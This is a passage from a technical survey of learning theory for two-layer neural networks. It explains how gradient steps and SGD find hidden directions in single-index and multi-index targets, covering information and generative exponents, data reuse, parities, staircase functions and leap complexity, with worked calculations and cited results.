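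The features also transfer to other targets. If a new polynomial of degree $p$ depends on the same $r$ directions, retraining the output layer to fit it takes only about $r^p$ examples, however large $d$ is. In a second experiment, the new target was $h_3$, which has no quadratic part to reveal its direction. The network began to learn $h_3$ from a few examples when its features had already been trained on the earlier target with at least $d^2$ examples.

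### One step with fewer examples

When $n$ is only proportional to $d$, the noise in the gradient has constant size and hides $Hw$, but not the target's linear part. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) study this case in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, for smooth activations and a width $m$ that is also proportional to $d$. They keep the linear part in the labels and fit the output weights on new examples.

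They prove that the first gradient is close to a matrix of rank one. Each hidden vector moves by a different multiple of the same vector,

$$\hat\beta=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n y_j\,x_j,$$

which estimates the linear part of the target. If the step is large enough, this appears as a "spike": one singular value of the weight matrix separates from the rest, and its singular vector aligns with the linear part.

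Whether the spike helps with nonlinear targets depends on the step size $\eta$. Ba and colleagues compare two step sizes for targets that depend on a single direction.

| | $\eta$ constant | $\eta$ proportional to $\sqrt m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each hidden vector | Small compared with its starting length | Comparable to its starting length |
| Compared with the initial random features | Better | Can be much better |
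| Compared with the best linear function of the input | Never better | Better for some targets |

With the small step, the features behave like a linear function of the input plus noise, and for odd activations this stays true after any fixed number of such steps. With the large step, the units respond nonlinearly along the learned direction. If the target and the activation both use the error function, an S-shaped curve, the squared error falls at least as fast as $d/n$. Common kernel methods can't learn any of the target's nonlinear part with this many examples. The hyperbolic tangent also beats the kernel limit when $n/d$ is large enough. But the general error bound includes ten times the error of one particular way of combining the units, so it improves on kernels only when the activation suits the target. Ba and colleagues expect most targets to need more than one step.

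*A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) analyses intermediate step sizes, with $\eta$ proportional to $m^\alpha$ for $\alpha$ between 0 and ½. As $\alpha$ passes ¼, ⅓, ⅜ and so on, further spikes appear in the matrix of hidden features, each corresponding to a polynomial of higher degree, but all these polynomials depend on the same learned direction. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) shows that one step with about $d$ examples can't learn more than a single direction of the target.

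### Parities with helpful inputs

The parity of $k$ uniformly random bits gives a gradient almost no signal. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, changed the input distribution so that the gradient can detect the relevant bits. The bits are $\pm1$, so the parity is the product of the $k$ relevant bits, and $k$ is odd. Half of the inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the relevant bits are all $+1$ or all $-1$ with equal probability, and the irrelevant bits are still random.

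When $k$ is odd, the product of $k$ equal bits is their common value, so every relevant bit equals the label in the second half of the inputs. In the uniform half, no single bit is correlated with the label. Over the whole distribution, each relevant bit therefore has correlation ½ with the label, and each irrelevant bit has correlation 0.

The first gradient step gives many units nearly equal weights on the relevant bits and almost no weight on the others. These units compute a ReLU-like function of $s$, the sum of the relevant bits, and the parity depends only on $s$. For $k=3$, the label is $-1,+1,-1,+1$ at $s=-3,-1,1,3$. The output layer can fit this zigzag by combining units with different slopes. Daniely and Malach continue to train both layers, but their steps are small enough that the hidden weights stay near their values after the first step. This keeps the rest of the analysis close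 to the convex case.

No method with fixed features can do this efficiently. Suppose a learner uses $N$ features with values between $-1$ and 1, and output weights of total length at most $B$. For $k\le d/16$, Daniely and Malach prove that some choice of relevant bits gives an average hinge loss, $\max(1-yf(x),0)$, of at least

$$\frac12-\frac{\sqrt N\,B}{2^k\sqrt2}.$$

So either $N$ or $B$ must be exponential in $k$, whereas the network's width can be polynomial in $k$.

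Leaving constants aside, the positive theorem's error bound is small only if $d$ is much larger than $k^{34}$, which is more than $10^{16}$ for $k=3$. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, so it gives no sample complexity. Daniely and Malach tested a related task at a realistic size by training a network with 512 hidden units to classify the sum of three handwritten digits as odd or even. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, while random features and a linearised network with the same number of units barely beat chance. This supports the claim that learned features matter, but every digit in the task is relevant, so the experiment doesn't test whether the gradient can identify a few relevant inputs among many.

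Even with helpful inputs, a network may not learn the parity everywhere. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) reports that networks trained on bits strongly biased towards one value quickly reach zero training loss but make errors on uniform inputs. Almost all the biased inputs have a similar number of ones, so the training set has few examples with other counts. Daniely and Malach avoid this problem by drawing half of the training inputs from the uniform distribution.

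Shi and colleagues generalised this kind of proof. They call a direction a gradient feature if, for a random starting vector, the first gradient is long enough and points close to that direction with probability at least $p$. They then compare the trained network with the best network of $r$ units that uses only such directions. If that best network has a low loss, gradient descent on both layers finds a predictor that is nearly as good. The trained network needs roughly $r^4/(p\,\varepsilon^4)$ hidden units for an added error of $\varepsilon$, so it needs more units to learn directions that the first gradient is less likely to point towards.

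The framework covers Daniely and Malach's problem, mixtures of Gaussians, and sums of several parities. For a single parity on uniform inputs, it still needs about $d^k$ examples. Shi and colleagues leave open whether networks also learn useful features later in training, since their analysis relies on the early gradients.

### What a second step adds

The proof in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second gradient step to improve the features from the first. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, worked out exactly what the second step adds when the width, the dimension and the number of examples grow in proportion. Their target is a sum of functions of separate directions, and their loss measures only the correlation between the network's output and the labels.

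The first step again moves every unit along $\hat\beta$, so it can't find a direction that has no linear part. After this step, each unit's response depends on $\hat y=\hat\beta\cdot x$, which is the prediction that $\hat\beta$ would make as a linear model. The second gradient therefore contains new vectors of the form

$$\hat\beta_q=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n y_j\,\hat y_j^{\,q}\,x_j,\qquad q=1,2,\dots$$

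With step sizes proportional to $m^{\alpha_1}$ and $m^{\alpha_2}$, both exponents below ½, the number of these vectors that stand out from the random starting weights is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{\alpha_2}{1/2-\alpha_1}\right\rfloor,$$

up to a limit set by the degree of the activation. For $\alpha_1=0.3$ and $\alpha_2=0.4$, two of them stand out. If $\alpha_1+\alpha_2$ is below ½, none do, and two steps on the same data have the same effect as one step of their combined size.

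Whether the new vectors point in useful directions depends on whether the second step reuses the data. Consider the target $y=z^3-3z$, where $z$ is the input's component along the unknown direction. It has no linear part, since $\mathbb{E}[zy]=0$. If the second step uses the same examples, the prediction $\hat y_j$ contains a contribution from example $j$ itself, equal to $y_j|x_j|^2/n$ or about $(d/n)\,y_j$. The sum for $q=2$ then includes a term proportional to $y_j^3x_j$, and

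$$\mathbb{E}[z\,y^3]=945-945+405-81=324.$$

So $\hat\beta_2$ has a clear component along the unknown direction, but the vector for $q=1$ doesn't, because $\mathbb{E}[z\,y^2]=0$ by symmetry. With fresh examples, $\hat y_j$ does not depend on the label $y_j$, and Moniri and Hassani prove that none of the new vectors align with a direction that lacks a linear part.

They confirmed the difference in a simulation of this cubic target with 14,000 input dimensions, 40,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units. The second singular vector of the hidden weights aligned with the true direction when the second step reused the examples, but no singular vector did when that step used a fresh batch. The theorem describes this alignment but doesn't bound the trained network's error. Such a bound would also require analyzing the output layer.

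## How many examples does it take to find one hidden direction?

A single gradient step finds a hidden direction only if the batch is large enough for the signal to stand out from the noise. Ordinary training takes many smaller steps, and the signal grows as the weights turn towards the direction. To work out how many examples this takes, theorists mostly study targets with only one direction to find. A single-index target has the form

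$$y=g(\theta\cdot x),$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length 1 and the link function $g$ turns the projection $z=\theta\cdot x$ into a label. The inputs are standard Gaussian. About $d$ examples contain enough information to identify $\theta$, but efficient algorithms often need many more.

### The information exponent

We can write the link function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, $g(z)=\sum_j c_j h_j(z)$. Its information exponent $k$ is the lowest degree $j\ge1$ with $c_j\neq0$. If the label has any linear correlation with $z$, then $k=1$, as with $g(z)=z$, the ReLU and $z^3$. The functions $z^2$ and $|z|$ are even, so they have no linear correlation with $z$, and both have $k=2$.

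The polynomial $z^3-3z$ has $k=3$. Its two terms each have $k=1$, but their linear parts cancel, since $\mathbb{E}[z\cdot z^3]=3$ and $\mathbb{E}[z\cdot 3z]=3$. So a small change to the link function can change the exponent a lot.

### How the overlap grows

Suppose that the learner knows $g$ and trains a single unit $g(w\cdot x)$ with one-pass SGD, rescaling $w$ to length 1 after every step. Let $m=w\cdot\theta$ be the overlap. By the Hermite identity, the average of half the squared error is

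$$\sum_{j\ge1}c_j^2\,(1-m^j).$$

When $m$ is small, the lowest power of $m$ dominates. A step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the overlap, on average, by about

$$\eta\,k\,c_k^2\,m^{k-1}.$$

At a random start, the overlap $m$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.01 for $d=10{,}000$. For $k=1$, the overlap grows at a constant rate from the beginning. For $k=2$, it grows exponentially. For $k=3$, its growth rate is proportional to $m^2$, which is 0.0001 at the start.

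Noise limits the step size. The gradient on a single example has length about $\sqrt d$, and almost all of it is at right angles to $\theta$. A step therefore lengthens $w$ to about $\sqrt{1+\eta^2d}$, and rescaling $w$ reduces the overlap by about $\tfrac12\eta^2d\,m$. Leaving constants aside, the overlap grows only if $\eta$ is below $m^{k-2}/d$. At this step size, the number of examples needed to double the overlap is about

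$$\frac{m}{\eta\,m^{k-1}}=\frac{d}{m^{2(k-2)}}.$$

For $k=3$, the first doubling takes about $d^2$ examples, and each later one takes a quarter as many as the one before. The first doubling therefore uses three quarters of all the examples. For $k=2$, every doubling takes about $d$ examples, and getting from $1/\sqrt d$ to 1 takes about $\tfrac12\log_2 d$ doublings. For $k=1$, the early doublings take few examples, and the total is about $d$. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) use this kind of signal-to-noise estimate in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*.

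Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, proved that these rates are correct up to logarithmic factors.

| Information exponent | Example of a link | Examples for one-pass SGD | For $d=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $z^3$ | $d$ | 10,000 |
| 2 | $z^2$ | $d\log d$ | 92,000 |
| 3 | $z^3-3z$ | $d^2$ | 100 million |
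| 4 | $h_4(z)$ | $d^3$ | 1 trillion |

The table leaves out constants, and the theorem that SGD succeeds requires more examples than the table shows, by a factor of $\log d$ for $k=2$ and $(\log d)^2$ for $k\ge3$. The matching lower bound for $k\ge3$ assumes small steps. Both results also assume that the overlap starts out positive, as it does for half of all random starts. When $k$ is odd and the overlap starts out negative, SGD turns $w$ towards a direction perpendicular to $\theta$.

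Once the overlap reaches any fixed size, about $d$ more examples bring it close to 1, whatever the exponent. For $k\ge2$, SGD therefore uses almost all its examples to raise the overlap from its small initial value. In simulations with $d=3{,}000$, Ben Arous and colleagues started SGD at an overlap of 0.5, and it quickly found the direction for both $z^2$ and $z^3-3z$. When they started it at random on the cubic and ran it for 90 million examples, the overlap stayed small for most of the run.

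Newer theorems cover ordinary SGD, which does not rescale $w$. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* proves that ordinary SGD also needs roughly $d^{k-1}$ steps for $k\ge2$, and credits *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) with extending the upper bounds to ordinary SGD.

### When the link function is unknown

A learner rarely knows the link function. If the unit's activation has Hermite coefficients $b_j$ instead of $c_j$, the part of the loss that depends on the overlap becomes $-\sum_j b_jc_jm^j$. Training can then fail in several ways. If the first nonzero product $b_jc_j$ is negative, SGD pushes $w$ away from $\theta$. If the loss is proportional to $-m^2+m^4$, SGD stops at $m=1/\sqrt2$, with $w$ only partly aligned with $\theta$. If a linear unit is trained to fit $z^2-1$, every product is zero, so $w$ moves at random.

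A network with several units can learn the link function too. Bietti, Bruna and colleagues, in *Learning Single-Index Models with Shallow Neural Networks* (2022), studied the network

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\sigma(\epsilon_i\,w\cdot x-b_i).$$

All $N$ ReLU units share one direction $w$. The signs $\epsilon_i=\pm1$ and the biases $b_i$ are random and stay fixed, while training changes $w$ and the output weights $a_i$. For any fixed $w$, fitting the output weights is a one-dimensional random-features problem in the variable $w\cdot x$.

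With a suitable penalty on the output weights and enough units, the average loss has stationary points only where $w$ is parallel or perpendicular to $\theta$. The required number of units does not depend on $d$. So not knowing the link adds no new points where training can get stuck, and the main difficulty is still that $w$ starts nearly perpendicular to $\theta$.

Bietti and colleagues then trained on a fixed set of $n$ examples with infinitesimal steps, first changing only $w$ and later both layers. For $k\ge3$, this method needs about $d^k$ examples because, as with a single gradient step, the weak signal at the start must exceed the noise in the measured gradient. For $k=3$ and $d=10{,}000$, that is a trillion examples, compared with 100 million for one-pass SGD with a known link.

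This extra factor of $d$ comes from controlling the gradient everywhere on the sphere at once. After training has found the direction, refitting the output weights on fresh examples learns the link function at a rate that doesn't depend on $d$.

### Smoothing the loss

The lower bound for correlational queries is a tolerance of about $d^{-k/4}$, which corresponds to only about $d^{k/2}$ examples, or one million when $k=3$ and $d=10{,}000$. The tolerance has this size because two targets $h_k$ with different random directions have a correlation of about $d^{-k/2}$, and a query's correlation with a typical target is at most about the square root of this, or $d^{-k/4}$.

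Damian and colleagues reached this bound by running one-pass SGD on a smoothed loss. They replace the loss at $w$ by its average over the points

$$\frac{w+\lambda r}{|w+\lambda r|},$$

where $r$ is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to $w$. Take $k=3$, so that the main part of the original loss is $-m^3$, and write $s=r\cdot\theta$. Odd powers of $s$ average to zero and $\mathbb{E}[s^2]\approx1/d$, so

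$$\mathbb{E}[(m+\lambda s)^3]\approx m^3+\frac{3\lambda^2}{d}\,m.$$

The smoothed loss therefore has a linear term in $m$, so its slope is no longer zero when $w$ is perpendicular to $\theta$. Dividing by $|w+\lambda r|^3$ makes the loss flatter overall, but it reduces the noise even more. The noise from one example varies across the points being averaged, so much of it cancels.

Damian and colleagues use $\lambda=d^{1/4}$, which is 10 for $d=10{,}000$. At the start of training, the smoothing divides the signal by about 10 and the noise by about 1,000. This advantage lasts until the overlap $m$ reaches about $d^{-1/4}$, or 0.1. Doubling the overlap from there takes $d/m^2$ examples, or one million. For general $k\ge3$, the total is about $d^{k/2}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

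The proof assumes a known link function. In experiments with $k=3$, 4 and 5 and up to 8,192 input dimensions, the number of examples grew roughly as $d^{k/2}$. Damian and colleagues conjecture that, with the right step size and batch size, the noise in ordinary minibatch SGD can have the same smoothing effect, which would make explicit smoothing of the loss unnecessary.

### Using each example twice

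In 2023 Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz conjectured that SGD also needs at least $d^{k/2}$ examples when the training set is fixed. Two groups disproved this the next year. The correlational bound assumes that each label enters the updates linearly, which is no longer true when SGD takes two steps on the same example.

Start a unit $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ at $w=0$, and follow only the part of the gradient that contains the label. The first step on $(x,y)$ gives $w=\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,y\,x$. If the second step uses the same example, the unit's input is now

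$$w\cdot x=\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,|x|^2\,y.$$

For Gaussian inputs, $|x|^2$ is close to $d$. With $\eta=c/d$, the unit's input is therefore about $c\,\sigma'(0)\,y$, and the second step adds

$$\eta\,y\,\sigma'\big(c\,\sigma'(0)\,y\big)\,x=\eta\,\big(\sigma'(0)\,y+c\,\sigma'(0)\,\sigma''(0)\,y^2+\cdots\big)\,x.$$

The update now contains powers of the label, even though the loss is still the squared error. On a fresh example, the update would remain linear in the label.

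*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) calls this "hidden progress", because after the first step the unit already responds differently to examples with different labels, even though its weights may still have no overlap with $\theta$.

One simulation used a single ReLU unit with 5,000 input dimensions and batches of 15,000 examples. For the target $h_3$, reusing the batch produced a clear overlap with the hidden direction $\theta$ after two steps, while fresh batches produced none. For $h_4$, neither method worked within a fixed number of steps. Since $h_4$ is even, replacing $\theta$ by $-\theta$ leaves every label unchanged. A unit perpendicular to $\theta$ therefore gets no push towards $\theta$ or $-\theta$ on average, and the overlap has to grow from its small random starting value.

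*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network can reach a low error this way. The algorithm takes two steps on each batch before moving on to new data, and it trains the hidden weights before the output weights. For any polynomial link, it needs a number of examples proportional to $d$, up to logarithmic factors, but the constant grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree.

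Both very small and large steps cause problems in the proof. A term containing $y^i$ is proportional to $c^i$, so very small steps make the terms with useful powers of the label too small, while large steps lose too much overlap when the algorithm rescales $w$. Lee and colleagues therefore take two fairly large steps, then move $w$ only a small part of the way to its new position. They also use polynomial activations with random coefficients, so that enough units respond to the right power of $y$.

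Ordinary ReLU networks also benefit from reusing examples. In the paper's simulation with 1,024 ReLU units and the target $h_3$, repeated gradient descent on one batch reached a low test error with roughly $d$ examples. One-pass SGD did not find the direction even with on the order of $d^2$ examples.

### The generative exponent

A learner that can transform the labels is not limited by the information exponent of the original link. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent $k^*$ as the smallest information exponent that can result from replacing the label $y$ with $T(y)$, where $T$ is any function for which $T(y)^2$ has a finite average. Equivalently, $k^*$ is the lowest degree $j\ge1$ for which the average of $h_j(z)$ over inputs with label $y$ depends on $y$.

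Take $g(z)=z^3-3z$ again. The label itself is uncorrelated with both $z$ and $z^2-1$. Its square is $y^2=z^6-6z^4+9z^2$, and since $\mathbb{E}[z^2]$, $\mathbb{E}[z^4]$, $\mathbb{E}[z^6]$ and $\mathbb{E}[z^8]$ are 1, 3, 15 and 105,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y^2(z^2-1)\big]=(105-90+27)-(15-18+9)=36.$$

Squaring the label therefore lowers the information exponent from 3 to 2. Squaring can't lower it to 1, because $y^2$ is an even function of $z$. Cubing the label does lower it to 1, because $y^3$ is correlated with $z$, as calculated earlier. So the generative exponent is 1.

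A threshold on the label shows more directly why this works. If $z^3-3z$ is greater than 2, then so is $z$, so a learner could estimate $\theta$ by averaging only the inputs whose labels exceed 2.

For the same link, the methods compare as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Examples | For $d=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | $d^3$ | 1 trillion |
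| One-pass SGD | $d^2$ | 100 million |
| One-pass SGD on the smoothed loss | $d^{3/2}$ | 1 million |
| SGD with two steps on each batch | $d$ | 10,000 |

A non-constant polynomial has generative exponent 2 if it is even and 1 otherwise. The information exponent can be infinite even when the generative exponent is 2. If $y=z\xi$, where $\xi$ is independent Gaussian noise, then the average label is zero for every input, so correlational queries give no information about $\theta$. But the average of $y^2$ for a given input is $z^2$, so $k^*=2$.

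### Which targets remain hard

Some links have a generative exponent above 2. Damian and colleagues give the example $g(z)=z^2e^{-z^2}$. Each positive label below the maximum is consistent with two values of $z^2$, one below 1 and one above. Under the Gaussian distribution, the probability of each value is inversely proportional to its distance from 1. The average of $z^2-1$ is therefore zero for every label, so no transformation of the label can correlate with it. Odd powers of $z$ also average to zero for every label because the link is even. The lowest degree that provides useful information is 4, so $k^*=4$.

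For $k^*\ge2$, Damian and colleagues proved that statistical-query algorithms need about $d^{k^*/2}$ examples to find $\theta$ in polynomial time, and they proved a similar bound for algorithms based on low-degree polynomials of the data. For $k^*=4$ and $d=10{,}000$, the bound is 100 million examples, although about 10,000 contain enough information. They also constructed smooth, bounded links with every possible generative exponent. Lattice-based methods can sometimes beat these bounds when the labels have no noise and the link is periodic.

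An algorithm that is given the link function can match the $d^{k^*/2}$ bound. It first applies the best transformation to the labels. When $k^*$ is even, it then averages the data into a matrix whose leading eigenvector is close to $\theta$. Lee and colleagues' SGD method needs more examples, about $d^{k^*-1}$ for $k^*\ge2$. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent*, the generalised gradient method in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) reaches the optimal rate by also perturbing and averaging the weights.

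When labels are very noisy, a target with a low generative exponent can still be hard to learn. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that heavy noise can create a large gap between the number of examples that contain enough information to learn the target and the number that efficient algorithms need. For links with a symmetry, such as even functions, this can happen although $k^*$ is at most 2.

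### Step sizes and other inputs

Reusing data helps only if the steps are large enough. *From Information to Generative Exponent* proves that as the first of the two steps on each example becomes smaller, the number of examples needed rises from about $d^{k^*-1}$ (or $d$, when $k^*=1$) to about $d^{k-1}$. The update still contains powers of the label, but they become too weak to matter. Bietti and colleagues' method reuses every example throughout training, but its steps are infinitesimally small, which may explain why their bound still depends on the information exponent.

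The same paper gives a method that goes beyond correlational queries in a single pass. Each example updates the output weight and then the hidden weights. The first update adds a multiple of $y$ to the output weight, so the hidden-weight update contains a term with $y^2$. If the output layer's learning rate is large enough, the method learns $z^3-3z$ from nearly $d$ examples, because the square of this link has information exponent 2.

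At $k^*=2$, the remaining question is whether a learner can avoid the factor of $\log d$. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* studies a link with this exponent. Transforming the labels can't remove the factor, because no transformation lowers the exponent to 1, but full-batch training can still do better than one pass.

The exponents also depend on the inputs. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) extends the theory to other input distributions that are the same in every direction. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that the information exponent no longer predicts how well SGD performs if the learner can choose its own inputs.

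Even moving the centre of the Gaussian can make a hard link easy. If the projection has mean $\mu$ instead of zero, the link $z^3-3z$ becomes $(z+\mu)^3-3(z+\mu)$, where $z$ is again a standard Gaussian. Its linear coefficient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[3(z+\mu)^2-3\big]=3\mu^2,$$

so the information exponent falls from 3 to 1 for every nonzero $\mu$. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) proves that, when the mean of the inputs is random, most single-index targets need only slightly more than $d$ examples. Real inputs are rarely centred exactly where the linear part of the target vanishes, so the largest costs in this theory are probably uncommon in practice.

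## How does a two-layer network learn several directions in stages?

A multi-index target depends on the input through a few directions instead of one:

$$f^*(x)=g(\theta_1\cdot x,\dots,\theta_r\cdot x),$$

where $r$ stays fixed as $d$ grows. A network may find some of these directions before others, and the early ones can make the later ones much easier to find. Whether they do depends on the terms that make up the target.

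The simplest examples have $d$ random bits as inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and a target that depends on only a few of them. The learner doesn't know which bits matter. Every function of the bits is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of different bits. Compare these two targets:

$$x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3.$$

Both functions depend on the same three bits and have degree 3, so they are about equally hard to learn with fixed features. The second is far easier for gradient descent. Theorists call it a staircase because each term adds one new bit to those in the previous term.

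### Following the gradients

Take one hidden unit with output weight $a$, hidden weights $w$ and no bias. With very small steps on the average of half the squared error, up to a rescaling of time, its $i$th hidden weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=a\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(x)-f(x))\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x_i\big].$$

A typical random starting weight has size $1/\sqrt d$, which tends to zero as $d$ grows, so let the hidden weights start at exactly zero. Suppose also that the network's output $f$ is still close to zero. While the weights are small,

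$$\sigma'(w\cdot x)\approx c_1+c_2\,(w\cdot x)+\tfrac12c_3\,(w\cdot x)^2,$$

where $c_k$ is the $k$th derivative of the activation at zero.

For the staircase, $f^*x_1=1+x_2+x_2x_3$, which averages 1. The weight $w_1$ therefore grows immediately, at the rate $ac_1$. For the second bit, $f^*x_2=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_3$, which averages zero, so $w_2$ doesn't move at first. But once $w_1$ is nonzero, $\sigma'$ contains the term $c_2w_1x_1$. Its product with $x_1$ averages $c_2w_1$, so $w_2$ starts to grow at the rate $ac_2w_1$. The third bit has $f^*x_3=x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_1x_2x_3$. When $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both nonzero, $\sigma'$ contains $c_3w_1w_2\,x_1x_2$, and $w_3$ grows at the rate $ac_3w_1w_2$. Integrating these rates one after another gives

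$$w_1\approx ac_1t,\qquad w_2\approx\tfrac12a^2c_1c_2t^2,\qquad w_3\approx\tfrac18a^4c_1^2c_2c_3t^4.$$

With $a=1$ and every $c_k=1$, as for an exponential activation, the weights at $t=0.2$ are about 0.2, 0.02 and 0.0002. The third is small but doesn't shrink as $d$ grows. The weights on irrelevant bits stay at zero.

For $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, $f^*x_1=x_2x_3$, so $w_1$ grows at the rate $ac_3w_2w_3$. Each of the three weights grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so if all of them start at zero, none moves. If they all start at $1/\sqrt d$ and $ac_3=1$, each follows $dw/dt=w^2$ and takes a time of about $\sqrt d$ to reach a fixed size, or 100 for $d=10{,}000$. SGD must also take smaller steps here because the early signal is weak.

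The target $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ lies in between. Again $w_1$ grows immediately. Once the network has fitted $x_1$, the remaining error is $x_1x_2x_3$, and

$$\frac{dw_2}{dt}\approx ac_3w_1w_3,\qquad \frac{dw_3}{dt}\approx ac_3w_1w_2.$$

If $w_2$ and $w_3$ are exactly zero, they stay zero. If they start at $1/\sqrt d$, and $ac_3w_1=1$, they grow exponentially and reach a fixed size after about $\tfrac12\log d$ units of time, or 4.6 for $d=10{,}000$.

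### What passes from one stage to the next

Earlier training affects a unit's next step only through the unit's own weights, which appear in $a$ and $\sigma'(w\cdot x)$, and through the remaining error $f^*-f$. The other hidden units enter the formula only through this error.

A unit's own weights produce the staircase effect. After a unit has gained weight on $x_1$, its slope $\sigma'$ varies with $x_1$, so the term $x_1x_2$ in the target contributes to the gradient for the unit's weight on $x_2$. Only terms that remain in the error affect the gradient, so once the network has fitted $x_1$, that term disappears from every unit's gradient.

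Each hidden unit takes only the raw inputs, never another hidden unit's output. A unit that learns to depend on $x_1$ and then $x_2$ changes from a function of $w_1x_1$ into a function of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, which is still one nonlinearity applied to a weighted sum of raw inputs. The product $x_1x_2$ appears only when the output layer adds several units together, so no hidden unit can use it as an input. Papers on staircases often call these targets hierarchical, but the word describes how the target's terms are nested, not what the network's layers do.

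### The merged-staircase theorem

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, worked out which targets on random bits a two-layer network can learn from $Cd$ examples, where $C$ may depend on the target and the desired error but not on $d$. A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be put in an order where each contains at most one bit that hasn't appeared before. For example, $x_1+x_1x_2+x_2x_3$ and $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ have this property, but $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ and $x_1+x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ don't.

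The theorem covers one-pass minibatch SGD in the mean-field scaling, with a smooth activation and independent, symmetric starting weights. As $d$ grows, training approaches a limiting process described by only $r+2$ numbers per unit. These are the unit's output weight, its weights on the $r$ relevant bits (which start at zero), and the length of the rest of its hidden vector.

The paper's subtitle calls the property "necessary and nearly sufficient". It is necessary because, without it, some relevant weights stay at zero throughout the limiting process, as $w_2$ and $w_3$ do for $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$. Whatever the step sizes, the squared error then never falls below the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms the network can't learn.

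The property is nearly sufficient because, for any set of terms that has it, almost every choice of coefficients gives a learnable target. The known exceptions come from symmetry. Swapping $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$ leaves $x_1+x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_4$ unchanged, so in the limiting process every unit keeps $w_1=w_2$ and $w_3=w_4$. The network must then give $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$ the same coefficient, but their coefficients in the target are 1 and 0. Training also failed in a simulation with the symmetric target $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_1x_2x_3$, but it succeeded after Abbe and colleagues changed the coefficients of $x_2$ and $x_3$ to 0.99 and 1.01.

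The sufficiency proof trains the hidden weights first and the output weights second. The second phase succeeds if the hidden vectors are varied enough. The staircase calculation suggests why they are, since $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ grow with different powers of $a$, so units with different output weights end up pointing in different directions. For general merged staircases, the main theorem uses a polynomial activation of degree $2^{8r}$, which is about 17 million for $r=3$. Simple staircases such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ need only a smooth activation with nonzero derivatives at zero up to order $r$, and the staircase's coefficients can be any nonzero numbers.

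Any linear method, such as a kernel method, needs on the order of $d^k$ examples to learn a target of degree $k$ whichever bits it depends on. For the three-term staircase with $d=1{,}000$, that is on the order of a billion examples, while the network needs some multiple of a thousand. The multiple may be large, since the proof's constant grows doubly exponentially with $r$. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that two-layer networks need a number of examples exponential in $r$, and that only deeper networks can avoid this.

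### Larger leaps

At finite $d$, a network can still learn targets without the merged-staircase property, because the relevant weights don't start at exactly zero. In the 2022 paper's simulation with $d=100$, the network began to learn $x_1+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4$, which skips one step of the staircase, after about 10,000 examples. When the target skipped two steps, it took about 250,000.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difficulty with a number they call the leap. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any one term adds, when the terms are put in the order that makes this number smallest. For $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$, the best order starts with $x_1$, and the second term then adds two variables, so the leap is 2. For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials replace the single bits, and each new variable counts as many times as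 the degree of its polynomial. The leap of $h_k(x_1)$ is therefore $k$, the same as its information exponent.

They conjecture that, for almost all coefficients, one-pass SGD needs about $d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

| Target on random bits | Leap | One-pass SGD (conjectured) | Linear methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | $d$ | at least $d^3$ |
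| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ | 2 | $d$, times logarithms | at least $d^3$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | $d^2$ | at least $d^3$ |
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 3 | $d^2$ | at least $d^4$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | $d^3$ | at least $d^4$ |

The number of examples needed depends mainly on the largest leap. Adding the single term $x_1$ to $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ reduces this number by a factor of $d$, because the network then has to find three new bits at once instead of four. These counts assume fresh examples at every step. Reusing examples can lower them, as it does for a single direction.

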